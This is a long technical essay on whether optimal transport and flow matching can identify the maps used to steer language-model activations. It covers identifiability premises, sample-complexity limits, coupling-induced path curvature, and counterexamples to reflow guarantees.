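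Stretching the x axis by a factor of two raises the squared distance of a horizontal move to 4 and leaves that of a vertical move at 1, so the vertical pairing is optimal. Stretching the y axis instead makes the horizontal pairing optimal. Since the two pairings tie on the original square, even a 1% stretch determines which one is optimal.

Hertrich and colleagues point out that when the target is shifted, or enlarged by one overall factor, the optimal coupling still matches the same points at their new positions. General linear changes of coordinates keep straight paths straight but can change which points are matched. In the unit square, both pairings have straight paths, so a researcher who looked only at the shape of the paths would miss the change in pairing.

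Two Gaussian clouds with equal covariances are an exception. Any affine change of coordinates keeps their covariances equal, so the optimal map is always a translation by the difference in means. When the clouds differ in shape, the map generally depends on the inner product. Two researchers, one using the Euclidean inner product and the other the causal one, could therefore fit different optimal maps to the same activations. By Brenier's theorem, each map would be the unique optimum for its inner product.

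### Premises that would identify the map

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues do have a positive result. They study counterfactual questions, such as what a patient's chest X-ray would have looked like had the patient been older. Their model is

x = f(c, u)

where x is the observation, c contains its known causes, and u is everything else that affects it. To answer the question, one recovers u from x and the actual c, then computes f(c*, u) with the changed cause c*. Steering has the same form if x is an activation, c records whether the text is polite, and u covers the rest of the text. The counterpart of a rude activation is then the activation that the model would have had if only the politeness had been different. The result is that, under certain premises, f is unique.

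One premise is that c and u are independent, so nothing else about the text varies with politeness. Sentences collected from the internet usually violate this, since toxic and non-toxic comments tend to be about different subjects. A researcher can get much closer to independence by writing a polite and an impolite version of each prompt. Independence is probably the easiest premise for activations to meet.

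Also, u must have as many dimensions as x, and f must be invertible in u. For activations this is mostly a modelling convention, because u can stand for whatever else determines the activation.

The distributions must have densities that stay between two positive bounds, on regions that are bounded and convex. Activations don't strictly have densities, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to data that have no density, and note that their conditions are often stronger than necessary. Convexity is a bigger problem, because a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the activations for the days of the week form a loop around a hole. A little noise would thicken the loop without filling the hole.

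The argument depends mostly on the premise that, for each c, f is the optimal transport map from u to x, and hence the gradient of a convex function. We can't test this premise from the observed distributions, because other choices of f would produce the same ones. In the one-number example, this premise rules out 2 − x. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compare it to an assumption in epidemiology, that exposure to a risk factor never lowers anyone's risk of disease, and say that whether it is appropriate depends on the context. A doctor may have good grounds for making such an assumption about a disease, but nobody has comparable grounds for making one about the layers of a language model.

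Finally, one has to fix a distribution for u, which nobody observes. The main theorem uses a uniform distribution on a cube. In one dimension this choice is harmless, but in more dimensions it can change the answer. The reason is that the route from x to its counterpart combines two optimal maps, one backwards and one forwards, and the combination need not be optimal. Suppose that f multiplies u by the left-hand matrix when the concept is absent and by the middle one when it is present. The right-hand matrix then takes an activation to its counterpart:

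| Concept absent | Concept present | From absent to present |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 0.3) |
| (0, 10) | (3, 10) | (3, 1) |

The left and middle matrices are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so each is an optimal map. The right-hand matrix isn't symmetric, so it can't be the optimal map from one set of activations to the other. Going through u gives a different map from applying Brenier's theorem directly to the two sets, though each map is unique under its own assumptions.

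The same example exposes a gap in the theorem, which is meant to show that the counterfactual map preserves a kind of order by turning the difference between two points by less than 90°. The right-hand matrix takes the difference (1, −1) to (0.7, 2), which is more than 90° away. The proof avoids this problem by measuring angles with an inner product that varies from point to point. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary version needs an extra condition, such as that the derivative matrices of the two maps commute (their product is the same in either order).

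The method was tested on points drawn from ellipses, where the right answers are known. Given one point and its angle, the model had to find the rest of the ellipse. With 50 evaluations of the velocity field, a flow trained on optimal transport pairs had an average error of 0.76%, against 2.30% for an ordinary flow. With two evaluations, the errors were 1.06% and 33.6%. Here the true f multiplies each coordinate of u by a positive number, so f is the gradient of a convex function. The experiment shows that the method works when its central premise holds, but not how often the premise holds.

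For chest X-rays there were no right answers to compare with, so the researchers used other checks, such as whether a classifier recognised the intended change in the altered image. They warn that passing such checks doesn't show that the map is identified. The usual test of steering, whether the model's output shows the concept, is the same kind of check.

### How many examples an optimal map needs

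Even if one accepts the Euclidean metric and wants only the optimal transport map, one still has to estimate it from samples. The obvious method, optimally matching the sampled source points to the sampled target points, defines the map only at those source points, as Hütter and Rigollet note. Steering also has to handle activations that weren't in the sample.

They also worked out how fast any method can improve with more data. With n samples from each side in d dimensions, and no special assumptions, no estimator can guarantee an average squared error that shrinks faster than

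n^(−2/d)

In 2,560 dimensions, halving this quantity takes 2^1280 (a 386-digit number) times as much data. Going from one example to 72 lowers the quantity by about 0.3%.

If the map has α bounded derivatives, the best possible rate improves to n^(−2α/(2α − 2 + d)), up to logarithmic factors. But for the squared error to fall as fast as 1/√n in 2,560 dimensions, α would have to be 1,279. These are worst-case results and leave out constants, so a particular map could be much easier to learn, though the researcher would need some reason to think that it was.

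Steering datasets are tiny by this standard. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted AcT to a few hundred sentences. Jin and colleagues reproduced it to compare it with FLAS, using 72 examples with and 72 without each concept.

Assuming the map is linear makes the problem far easier. Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari (2019), in *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation*, estimate the Gaussian formula from sample means and covariances, and prove that the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so four times the data halves it. But 72 examples are too few to estimate even a linear map this way in 2,560 dimensions. The sample covariance shows no variation in 2,489 directions, so the inverse square root in the formula doesn't exist without further assumptions. AcT can use 72 examples because it fits only a slope and an intercept for each coordinate.

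Fitting those slopes may not improve steering over a simple difference in means. Jin and colleagues compared methods on AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 for a combination of concept, instruction following and fluency. AcT at a single layer scored 0.144 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.270 on Gemma-2-9B, while the difference in means scored 0.178 and 0.322. The comparison is loose because they took the difference-in-means scores from the AxBench paper.

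Estimating a more flexible map is most likely to be feasible if activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the space around them. *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) reviews results on how low dimension helps in estimating the transport distance between distributions. If the data lie on a manifold of dimension m, the error shrinks as n^(−1/m), where n is the number of samples. When the two distributions differ in dimension, the smaller dimension determines the rate. Halving the error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and about a thousand times as much in ten.

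These results concern the distance, a single number, but steering needs the map. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025), a review, describes the extension to maps as a conjecture, with good results for the special case in which one distribution consists of separate points. Assuming that activations lie on a low-dimensional curved surface would make the map easier to estimate, but it also removes the guarantee of a unique optimal map, because such activations have no density in the full space. (If both sets lie in the same flat subspace, one can apply Brenier's theorem inside it.) Allowing maps that split a point between several targets does not solve the estimation problem. *Estimation of Stochastic Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) proves a lower bound for that case too, and in high dimensions its sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/d).

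A dataset with so few examples can't distinguish a linear map from a curved one. Unless 72 points in 2,560 dimensions are affinely dependent, some affine map sends them to any 72 targets. There are about 6 × 10^103 ways to pair 72 source activations with 72 target activations, and each pairing can be reproduced exactly by an affine map. So for any curved map, some affine map gives the same results on the activations in such a dataset, and only new activations could show a difference between the two.

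## Why flow matching bends paths even when the concept is linear

Suppose that data were unlimited and that a concept really were a translation, so that adding the difference in means gave exactly the right result for every activation. Flow matching could still learn curved paths, because the curvature can come from how the training procedure pairs the points. Li and colleagues and *UniSteer* both train their flows this way. (FLAS, which learns from text, does not.)

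### From straight lines to a velocity field

The procedure starts with straight lines. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, call it rectified flow, and it runs as follows:

1. Draw a source point X₀ and a target point X₁ from some coupling. By default the two draws are independent.
2. Draw a time t between 0 and 1, and go that fraction of the way along the line between them, to X_t = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁.
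3. Train a network v to predict the line's velocity, X₁ − X₀, from the position X_t and the time t, by minimising E‖v(X_t, t) − (X₁ − X₀)‖².
4. To move a new point, start from it at time 0 and follow v until time 1.

The network receives a position and a time, but not the pair that produced them. Lines from many pairs can pass through the same position at the same time, and the single prediction with the lowest squared error is their average velocity:

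v(x, t) = E[X₁ − X₀ | X_t = x]

Even a perfect network has some loss left over if lines that pass through the same point at the same time have different velocities. *Coarse-Graining Optimal Transport for Rollout-Free Post-Training of Flow Matching* (Lim, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss into the network's error in fitting the average velocity and the spread of the velocities around that average. The spread depends only on the coupling.

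Liu and colleagues prove that if points follow the average velocity, their distribution matches that of X_t at every moment, so they end up in the target distribution. But individual points generally don't follow the original lines, because those lines can cross at the same place and time, which the paths of a well-behaved velocity field can't do.

In the earlier four-point example, if we pair A = (0, 0) with D = (2, 1) and B = (0, 1) with C = (2, 0), the two lines cross at (1, 0.5) at half time. Adding a little random spread to each point makes the field smooth. The picture is symmetric about the horizontal line at height 0.5, so the average vertical velocity on that line is zero and no path can cross it. A learned path that starts near A heads towards D for the first half of the time, turns sharply near the crossing, and finishes near C instead of D, even though every training line was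 straight.

### A translation with curved paths

Let the source be a standard Gaussian, N(0, I), and the target the same Gaussian shifted by m, N(m, I). The steering vector is then m.

Under independent coupling, the centre of the cloud at time t is tm. The spread in each direction is

s(t) = √((1 − t)² + t²)

which is 1 at both ends but only 0.71 at half time. This is because X_½ is the average of two independent points, and averages vary less than single draws. The flow has to reproduce the narrower cloud, so its points must squeeze together and then spread out again.

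The covariance between the velocity X₁ − X₀ and the position X_t is 2t − 1 in each direction. Dividing by the variance of X_t gives the average velocity at each position:

v(x, t) = m + (2t − 1)/s(t)² · (x − tm)

Since (2t − 1)/s² is the growth rate of s, a point that starts at z(0) follows

z(t) = tm + s(t) z(0)

If m = (4, 0) and z(0) = (0, 2), the point ends at (4, 2), where the steering vector would also send it. But at t = 1/2 it is at (2, 1.41) instead of (2, 2). Its initial velocity is (4, −2) because its possible targets are centred on (4, 0), and its final velocity is (4, 2) because its possible origins are centred on (0, 0).

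If we instead pair each x with x + m, every line has velocity m, so the average velocity is m everywhere and every path is straight. The source, target and endpoint map are the same as before, so the paths differ only because the coupling changed.

The amount of bending in the first version doesn't depend on m at all. Petrović, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Global Transport Couplings for Classifier-Free Guided Flows*, consider a flow between two identical standard Gaussians, where nothing needs to move. Under independent coupling, a point at x still has an acceleration of

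x / ((1 − t)² + t²)²

The point moves 29% of the way towards the origin and then returns to where it started. Shifting the target by m adds a steady drift along m to this motion and replaces x with x − tm in the formula. The path in the translation example curves because the point moves in and out while it drifts along m.

The detour also grows with the number of dimensions. In 2,560 dimensions, a typical draw from N(0, I) has a length of about 51, so at half time its path is about 15 units away from the straight line. That detour would be far larger than the 4-unit translation in the example above.

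Wherever the flow is well defined, independent flow matching recovers a translation exactly at the endpoint for a source cloud of any shape, not just a Gaussian one, though points generally take indirect paths. When the target is an exact copy of the source, swapping the two under independent coupling only reverses the direction of travel, so the velocity at time 1 − t is minus the velocity at time t. Each point therefore retraces its path in the second half and ends where it started. Hertrich and colleagues prove that shifting the target by m changes the field from v(x, t) to v(x − tm, t) + m. This adds a steady drift to each point's motion, for a total displacement of m.

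### Other Gaussians, and mixtures

For jointly Gaussian pairs, the average velocity is a linear regression of X₁ − X₀ on X_t. Let the means be m₀ and m₁, the covariances Σ₀ and Σ₁, and the covariance of X₁ with X₀ be C. With m_t = (1 − t)m₀ + tm₁, the formula of Hertrich and colleagues is equivalent to

v(x, t) = m₁ − m₀ + B_t Σ_t⁻¹ (x − m_t)

B_t = tΣ₁ − (1 − t)Σ₀ + (1 − t)C − tCᵀ

Σ_t = (1 − t)²Σ₀ + t(1 − t)(C + Cᵀ) + t²Σ₁

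At each moment the velocity is an affine function of position, so the endpoint map is also affine. The paths can still curve because B_t Σ_t⁻¹ changes with time.

Hertrich and colleagues also show that a single round of training gives the optimal transport map between two Gaussians if the coupling is independent (C = 0) and Σ₀ and Σ₁ can be diagonalised together, which means that the two clouds have the same principal axes. Along an axis where the spread goes from σ₀ to σ₁, at time t the flow has multiplied a point's distance from the centre by √((1 − t)²σ₀² + t²σ₁²)/σ₀. At t = 1 this factor is σ₁/σ₀, as optimal transport requires, so the endpoints are optimal even though the paths between them are curved.

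In one dimension, any coupling with a well-defined flow gives the optimal map after one round, because points on a line can't overtake each other.

Real activations probably form several clusters, for instance by topic. If the pairs come from a mixture of Gaussians, the field is

v(x, t) = Σ α_k(x, t) w_k(x, t)

Here w_k is the Gaussian field for component k, and α_k is the probability that a pair passing through x at time t belongs to that component. Suppose that rude and polite answers each fall into the same three topics. Independent coupling produces nine components, six of which pair a rude answer on one topic with a polite answer on another. As a point moves, the weights α_k change, so its velocity becomes a different blend of the fields w_k. The combined field is therefore nonlinear in x even if politeness adds the same vector in every topic.

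When the set of target activations is finite, each target is a component of zero width. *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching* (Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi, 2026) proves that the exact flow from a Gaussian source then carries almost every starting point to one of those targets. An exact fit to 72 examples would therefore reproduce only those 72 activations. Hertrich and colleagues note that a neural network generalises because it only approximates the exact field, so the shape of a path fitted to few examples also depends on how the network smooths between them.

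### Changing coordinates

Independent flow matching has one clear advantage over optimal transport for anyone who doubts that Euclidean distance is the right measure in activation space. If we apply the same invertible change of coordinates, x → Ax + b, to both clouds, the paths and endpoints are the old ones in the new coordinates. Straight lines stay straight, and each velocity X₁ − X₀ becomes A(X₁ − X₀). Averaging is linear, so the average velocity changes in the same way, and Hertrich and colleagues show that the original field v(x, t) becomes Av(A⁻¹(x − b), t).

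Optimal transport doesn't have this property, as the earlier unit square showed. To see the difference with Gaussians, let the source be N(0, I) and let the target have mean zero and the covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Independent flow matching and optimal transport agree on the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Now double the second coordinate of every point:

| | Matrix rows | Where (1, 0) goes | Average squared distance |
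|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flow matching | (2, 0.5), (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 10 |
| Optimal transport | (1.63, 0.77), (0.77, 2.20) | (1.63, 0.77) | 9.12 |

After the stretch, the flow-matching map is the original map expressed in the new coordinates, but the optimal map is different. The clouds no longer share principal axes, so the condition under which one round of flow matching gives the optimal map fails.

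Independent flow matching therefore gives the same endpoint map under the Euclidean and the causal inner product, provided that the networks fit the field exactly. The same is true if we pair activations by prompt, since those pairs don't depend on coordinates, but not if we use distances to choose the pairs.

### Same-prompt pairs

The pairs can also come from prompts. Li and colleagues mention two earlier steering methods that collect verbose and concise answers to the same prompt. The pairing can determine whether flow matching's paths bend, but it doesn't affect the difference in means, because shuffling the pairs leaves both averages unchanged.

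If the concept adds m and changes nothing else, same-prompt pairing matches each x with x + m and gives straight paths. In practice the two versions will differ in other ways as well. Suppose, then, that in the translation example each coordinate of X₀ has correlation ρ with the same coordinate of X₁. By the Gaussian formula, the path is still tm + s(t)z(0), but now

s(t)² = (1 − t)² + t² + 2ρt(1 − t)

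To compare the results, one can use the straightness measure of Liu and colleagues. It takes the squared difference between a point's velocity and its overall displacement, averaged over points and times, and it is zero only for straight paths at constant speed. In two dimensions:

| Correlation ρ | Half-time position from (0, 2) | Straightness measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | (2, 1.41) | 0.86 |
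| 0.5 | (2, 1.73) | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | (2, 1.95) | 0.007 |
| 1 (x with x + m) | (2, 2) | 0 |

All four flows end at (4, 2). Shuffling well-matched pairs before training would be enough to turn nearly straight paths into visibly curved ones.

Even correct pairs don't always give straight paths. If the concept rotated the cloud of activations by 180 degrees, each x would pair with −x, and every line between a pair would pass through the centre halfway through the flow. The average velocity there would be zero, and the flow would no longer be well defined.

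### Minibatch optimal transport and Sinkhorn couplings

When no natural pairs exist, a common approach is minibatch optimal transport. Each training step draws k source points and k target points, finds the optimal one-to-one matching between them, and trains on those pairs. Li and colleagues do this with activations. Boïté and colleagues study the coupling that results from averaging over all possible batches. With k = 1 it is the independent coupling, and as k grows it approaches the optimal one. For a translation by m, the optimal coupling pairs x with x + m, so larger batches should straighten the paths.

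*Scaling Online Optimal Transport Minibatches for Flow Matching* (Chen and Levine, 2026) tested almost exactly this case. The source was an 8 × 8 grid of 64 Gaussian clusters, and the target was the same grid shifted horizontally. Batches of 128 still paired many points with the wrong cluster, while larger batches, up to 8,192, made fewer such mistakes. A batch of 128 has two points per cluster on average, but the count varies by chance. If a cluster has three source points and only one target point, the surplus source points have to be paired with other clusters.

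High dimensions make small batches less effective. Petrović and colleagues analyse a simplified version of minibatch transport between two standard Gaussians, in which one fits a Gaussian to each batch and uses the optimal map between the fitted Gaussians. They compute the root-mean-square acceleration along the flow for d dimensions and batches of n:

- independent coupling: √((2 + 3π/4)d)
- minibatch transport: about √(d(d² + 18d + 41)) / 2n for large n
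- exact optimal transport: 0

In two dimensions, a batch of 128 lowers the acceleration from 2.95 to about 0.05. In 2,560 dimensions, the independent value is about 106, and the approximation falls to a tenth of that only at around 6,200 examples per batch, where the terms it omits may matter. AcT uses only a few hundred sentences, too few to fill one such batch.

Matching very large batches exactly takes a lot of computation, so researchers use the Sinkhorn algorithm. It minimises the transport cost plus a penalty, of strength ε, for departing from independent coupling. As ε goes to zero, the result approaches the one-to-one matching, and as ε grows, it approaches the independent coupling. Klein, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *On Fitting Flow Models with Large Sinkhorn Couplings*, used the algorithm on batches of 2,048 to about 2.1 million points. They measured curvature as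 Liu and colleagues did and found that it generally fell as the batch grew, both in synthetic tasks with 32 to 256 dimensions and in image generation.

The effect on few-step generation was large. The table gives their results on ImageNet-32, a dataset of small photographs, for different numbers of solver steps. The scores are Fréchet Inception Distances, which compare generated images with real ones. Lower scores are better.

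| Coupling | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Adaptive solver (about 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66.4 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 5.55 |
| Sinkhorn, batch of 2,048 | 38.2 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.89 |
| Sinkhorn, batch of 65,536 | 33.1 | 15.1 | 9.28 | 4.88 |
| Sinkhorn, batch of 524,288 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 9.19 | 4.85 |

With four steps, the largest batch halved the distance, but the couplings differed by about one point when the solver was accurate. That pattern would be expected if the coupling mainly changes the route, since a coarse solver handles straight routes well and curved ones badly. In the translation example, a single Euler step under independent coupling sends every starting point to the target's mean.

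Other experiments showed smaller benefits. Boïté and colleagues trained on two image datasets with batches of up to 8,192. Larger batches helped mainly when the solver took 10 steps, and on one dataset they made the images worse at 50 and 100 steps. In a simple model with two target points, they calculated that cutting the solver from 25 steps to 10 without losing accuracy would require raising k from 1 to 90. Chen and Levine found that training with larger batches improved image quality on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-64. However, an adaptive solver, which adjusts its step size as it runs, then needed slightly more evaluations of the velocity field, 147 instead of 142 on CIFAR-100 and 187 instead of 184 on ImageNet-64.

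One possible reason is that a coupling with straight ideal paths can be hard for a network to learn. Lim and colleagues point out that when the target is a finite set of points, the optimal map sends neighbouring source points to different targets, so the velocity has to change sharply over short distances. A network that smooths out these changes will bend the paths again. *Beyond Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly notes that pairing points by closeness alone can still leave the learned paths curved. So a curved path doesn't show that the coupling was poor or that the concept is curved.

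*Flow Matching with Semidiscrete Couplings* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the batches altogether. The method learns one number for each stored target in advance, then uses these numbers to match every new source point against the whole dataset. This removes the errors from small batches, but it still pairs points by distance, so it brings back the dependence on coordinates.

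### The schedule

So far each training pair has been joined by a straight line at constant speed. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that the flow depends on this choice as well as on the coupling. More generally, one can use

X_t = a(t)X₀ + b(t)X₁

where a falls from 1 to 0 and b rises from 0 to 1, and train the network to predict a′(t)X₀ + b′(t)X₁. The pair (a, b) is the schedule. One natural choice is a = cos(πt/2) and b = sin(πt/2), which makes a² + b² = 1 at all times.

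In the translation example, this schedule reverses the effect of the coupling. Starting from (0, 2), the half-time positions are:

| Coupling | Linear schedule | Cosine–sine schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | (2, 1.41) | (2.83, 2) |
| x with x + m | (2, 2) | (2.83, 2.83) |

All four flows end at (4, 2). Under independent coupling, the variances a² and b² now add to 1, so the cloud keeps its width and every point moves in a straight line. With perfect pairs, X_t is (a + b)X₀ + bm, and a + b rises to 1.41 halfway through, so the paths bulge outwards.

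The straight path in the top right starts fast and slows to a stop. Under Liu and colleagues' measure, this change in speed is a departure from straightness. The flow scores 3.74, compared with 0.86 for the curved flow beside it.

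## What a straight path does and does not show

Most of the curves described so far came from how training paired the points, and a second round of training can often remove them. Liu and colleagues call a single round rectification and its repetition reflow. Reflow straightens paths, but a straight path, like a curved one, is weak evidence about which source point belongs with which target point and about the shape of a concept.

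### Rectification and its guarantees

Rectification uses flow matching to make new pairs. A flow trained on a coupling (X₀, X₁) moves each source point Z₀ along a path, and the endpoint of that path, Z₁, becomes its new partner. Reflow trains the next flow on the pairs (Z₀, Z₁).

In the earlier example of translation by m = (4, 0), training on independent pairs gave curved paths, but every x still ended at x + m. The second round therefore trains on the pairs (x, x + m), which give straight paths. Whether a researcher reports curved or straight paths can depend on how many rounds of training they ran.

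Liu and colleagues prove two guarantees, which hold whenever the flows are well defined. The first is that the transport cost never rises:

E[c(Z₁ − Z₀)] ≤ E[c(X₁ − X₀)]

This is true for every convex cost c at once, including distance and squared distance. The proof uses the fact that, under a convex cost, the cost of an average is at most the average of the costs. The velocity at each position is an average over the lines that pass through it, and a point's displacement is the average of its velocity over time, so the inequality applies twice.

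For squared distance, the saving has an exact formula:

E‖X₁ − X₀‖² − E‖Z₁ − Z₀‖² = S + V

S = ∫₀¹ E‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − Ż_t‖² dt

V = ∫₀¹ E‖(X₁ − X₀) − E[X₁ − X₀ | X_t]‖² dt

Here Ż_t is the velocity of a point at time t. S is the straightness measure used in the earlier tables. V measures how much the training lines cross and equals the lowest loss any network can reach on those pairs. In the translation example, the independent pairs have an average squared distance of 20, with 16 from the shift and 4 from the random spread. One round reduces the average to 16. This reduction of 4 is the sum of S = 4 − π, or about 0.86, and V = π, or about 3.14.

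The second guarantee follows from the first. The cost can't fall below zero, so the savings from all the rounds can't add up to more than the initial cost. After K rounds, at least one round must have had

S + V ≤ E‖X₁ − X₀‖² / K

The lowest S over the rounds therefore tends to zero, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the last round has the lowest S. The bound can also be very loose. In the example, it guarantees an S below the first round's 0.86 only after 24 rounds, but S reaches zero in the second round. Liu and colleagues found that one round of reflow left their image-generating flows nearly straight, and they advise against many rounds because estimation errors accumulate.

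Both guarantees assume straight training lines with constant speed. With the cosine–sine schedule, reflow can make the paths less straight. Its first round, on independent pairs, gave straight paths with uneven speed (S = 3.74). A second round would train on the perfect pairs (x, x + m), and training on those pairs produced the paths that bulge outwards (S = 5.53).

### Reading the measures

S equals the energy of the flow minus the average squared displacement. The earlier arch and the straight path that speeds up from rest both have an S of 1⅓, so checking whether a path bends requires looking at the velocity's direction separately from its size.

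S also has units, and doubling every activation multiplies it by four. Only the value zero means the same thing in all affine coordinates.

A low training loss doesn't imply straight paths, because V describes the training pairs and S describes the flow that results from them. One of the counterexamples below has a V close to zero and a large S.

### Straight couplings that aren't optimal

Liu and colleagues call a coupling straight if rectification leaves it unchanged. When the flow is well defined, this is equivalent to V = 0. Every optimal coupling with a well-defined flow is straight, because rectification can't lower a cost that is already minimal, so the saving S + V must be zero.

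In one dimension, a straight coupling is also optimal, because it must preserve the order of the points, and the order-preserving coupling is optimal for every convex cost. AcT's sorting produces this coupling for each coordinate separately. In two or more dimensions, points can go around each other, so a straight coupling need not be optimal.

Liu (2022), in *Rectified Flow*, a follow-up by one of the three researchers, gives rotation as an example. Take a standard Gaussian in the plane and pair each point with its position after a quarter turn about the origin. The point (2, 0) goes to (0, 2) in a straight line through (1, 1). At every moment the whole cloud is a turned and shrunken copy of itself, so no two points are ever in the same place, and V = 0. If J is the matrix of the quarter turn, the velocity field is

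v(x, t) = ((2t − 1)x + Jx) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

This coupling moves points an average squared distance of 4. But the source and target distributions are identical, so the optimal map leaves every point in place, and its average squared distance is 0. Reflow never reaches that map from this coupling, because the coupling is already straight.

Straight paths do not mean that one steering vector would work, because a map can move different points in different directions. For example, it can move (2, 0) by (−2, 2) and (0, 2) by (−2, −2), both along straight paths.

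### Liu's gradient condition

The term Jx in that field moves points round the origin without changing the density, and Liu proposed a way to remove such terms. He requires the velocity field to be a gradient, v = ∇f, where the potential f gives a number for each position and time. In the rotation example, the best-fitting gradient field is

v(x, t) = (2t − 1)x / ((1 − t)² + t²)

This is the in-and-out motion that independent pairing produced earlier, and it returns every point to where it started. One restricted round therefore lowers the cost from 4 to 0.

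Liu then claimed that, under mild conditions, three statements are equivalent for this restricted procedure: the coupling is optimal, rectification leaves it unchanged, and the lowest loss is zero. To prove that zero loss implies optimality, he shows that if a gradient field has straight paths, one can adjust f by a function of time so that

f(y, 1) − f(x, 0) ≤ ½‖y − x‖²

for every start x and end y, with equality when the flow carries x to y. The average of the left-hand side depends only on the source and target distributions. No coupling can then have a lower cost than the flow's.

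If this were true in general, a researcher could certify an optimal map just by checking the training loss. However, ordinary rectification gives the same result in all affine coordinates, and Hertrich and colleagues show that the version restricted to gradient fields doesn't. A smooth field is a gradient only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric, and stretching one coordinate can destroy the symmetry. The restricted procedure therefore requires choosing an inner product, which ordinary reflow avoids.

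### Clusters with a gap between them

Hertrich and colleagues also found a gap in the proof. The inequality requires straight paths everywhere in space, but a zero loss guarantees them only where there are points.

In their counterexample, the source has two small clusters, centred at (−2, 1) and (2, −1), and the target has two clusters of the same shape, centred at (−2, −1) and (2, 1). Each source cluster can move vertically or horizontally:

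| Pairing | Moves | Potential, with position (x, y) | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | (−2, 1) to (−2, −1), and (2, −1) to (2, 1) | −2y on the left, 2y on the right | 4 |
| Horizontal | (−2, 1) to (2, 1), and (2, −1) to (−2, −1) | 4x above, −4x below | 16 |

Both flows have straight paths, constant speeds, gradient fields and zero loss, yet one has four times the transport cost of the other. In the horizontal flow, the potential rises to the right above the x axis and to the left below it, so it has to switch direction in the empty strip between. Paths in the strip wouldn't be straight, but no points go there, so the loss stays at zero. Liu's inequality fails for the two vertical moves, where the left-hand sides add up to 16 and the right-hand sides to 4.

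Restricted reflow that starts from the horizontal pairing never leaves it. When Hertrich and colleagues started from independent pairs instead, the flow reached neither pairing in the first few rounds. It split each source cluster between the two target clusters and then hardly changed.

This can happen even when the source has no gap. In another of their examples, the source is a standard Gaussian whose left half moves by (−2, 2) and whose right half moves by (2, −2), which opens a gap between them. The root-mean-square distance moved is 2.83, compared with an optimum of 2.66. Five rounds of restricted reflow reduced it only to 2.79, but adding random noise to the source points before each round brought it down to about the optimum.

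This matters for steering because activations probably form clusters. Hertrich and colleagues observe that datasets in applications are often disconnected, though they didn't study language models. Suppose the source clusters are rude answers about cooking, at (−2, 1), and about football, at (2, −1). If the polite cooking answers are at (−2, −1), the vertical pairing preserves the topic. If they are at (2, 1), the horizontal pairing preserves it, and the vertical one, which moves activations a shorter distance, turns every cooking answer into a football answer. Both flows have perfectly straight paths, so we have to read the texts to tell which pairing preserves the topic.

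### A tiny loss far from the optimum

The second counterexample is the half turn from earlier, X₁ = −X₀, applied to a standard Gaussian. All the lines meet at the origin at half time, but at any other time a position x lies on only one line, whose velocity is −2x/(1 − 2t). This velocity field is a gradient, and its loss is zero because the instant when the lines meet has no weight in an average over time. The mean squared displacement is 4 per dimension, while the optimum is again 0.

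The problem remains even without the ill-defined flow. Adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of X₀ makes the flow well defined, and the lowest loss is then about 0.03 per dimension. The mean squared displacement of the pairs is still 4 per dimension, and the optimal mean squared displacement is still almost 0.

The paths are also far from straight. Each point moves toward the origin until it is within about 0.5% of its starting distance from it, then turns back and finishes close to where it began. S is about 3.97 per dimension, over a hundred times the loss. One round of rectification does find the optimal map in this case, but the low loss on the original pairs did not show that those pairs were so far from optimal.

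Hertrich and colleagues correct Liu's theorem by adding an assumption. The three statements are equivalent if:

- the coupling gives a well-defined flow, which excludes X₁ = −X₀;
- the potential is smooth, with two continuous derivatives in space and one in time;
- at intermediate times the points X_t spread over the whole space, which excludes the separated clusters.

Liu had already stated the first two conditions, and the third is new. A researcher cannot check any of them by looking at a training loss.

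### Where reflow with minibatches ends up

Reflow alone may not settle on a usable straight flow. One possible end point is the pairing X₁ = −X₀. In *Limit Points of Reflow with Minibatch Optimal Transport*, Chambolle and Hertrich (2026) also show that a sequence of straight couplings can approach one that isn't straight, though they don't know whether reflow ever produces such a sequence. They therefore studied a version that re-matches the pairs by minibatch optimal transport before each round.

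If the batches have N pairs, then in any coupling that this procedure approaches, re-matching N of the pairs can't lower their total squared distance. Chambolle and Hertrich prove that, if the source has a density, such a coupling is straight and its flow is well defined. This improves on plain reflow, but a coupling is optimal only if it passes the re-matching test for every N. In the plane, rotating a standard Gaussian by 180°/N passes for batches of N and fails for N + 1. With batches of two, the quarter turn passes, although it moves points by a mean squared distance of 4. With batches of 128, the corresponding rotation is only 1.4°, and the mean squared distance is about 0.001.

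Restricting the velocity to gradients helps further. Chambolle and Hertrich prove that a coupling that the combined procedure leaves unchanged is optimal if, roughly speaking, the cloud at some intermediate time has no gaps. They expect this condition to be infeasible to check in practice.

Without it, the procedure can stop at a map that isn't optimal. In one of their examples, the source and target are the same seven small clusters, evenly spaced round a circle. The optimal map leaves every cluster where it is. The map that moves each cluster to the next one round the circle is also straight, and with batches of three the procedure never changes it, with or without the gradient restriction.

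For example, a batch of weekday names might contain four of the moves: Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday to Thursday, Friday to Saturday and Sunday to Monday. Re-matching these pairs can leave Monday where it is and send Wednesday to Tuesday, Friday to Thursday and Sunday to Saturday. That takes three steps between neighbours instead of four, which lowers the transport objective by a quarter. No batch of three can be re-matched to lower it. In the simulations, batches of four changed the coupling very slowly, while batches of 256 came close to the optimum in two rounds.

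But for the concept "one day later", the suboptimal map is the correct one, so larger batches would move the flow away from the concept.

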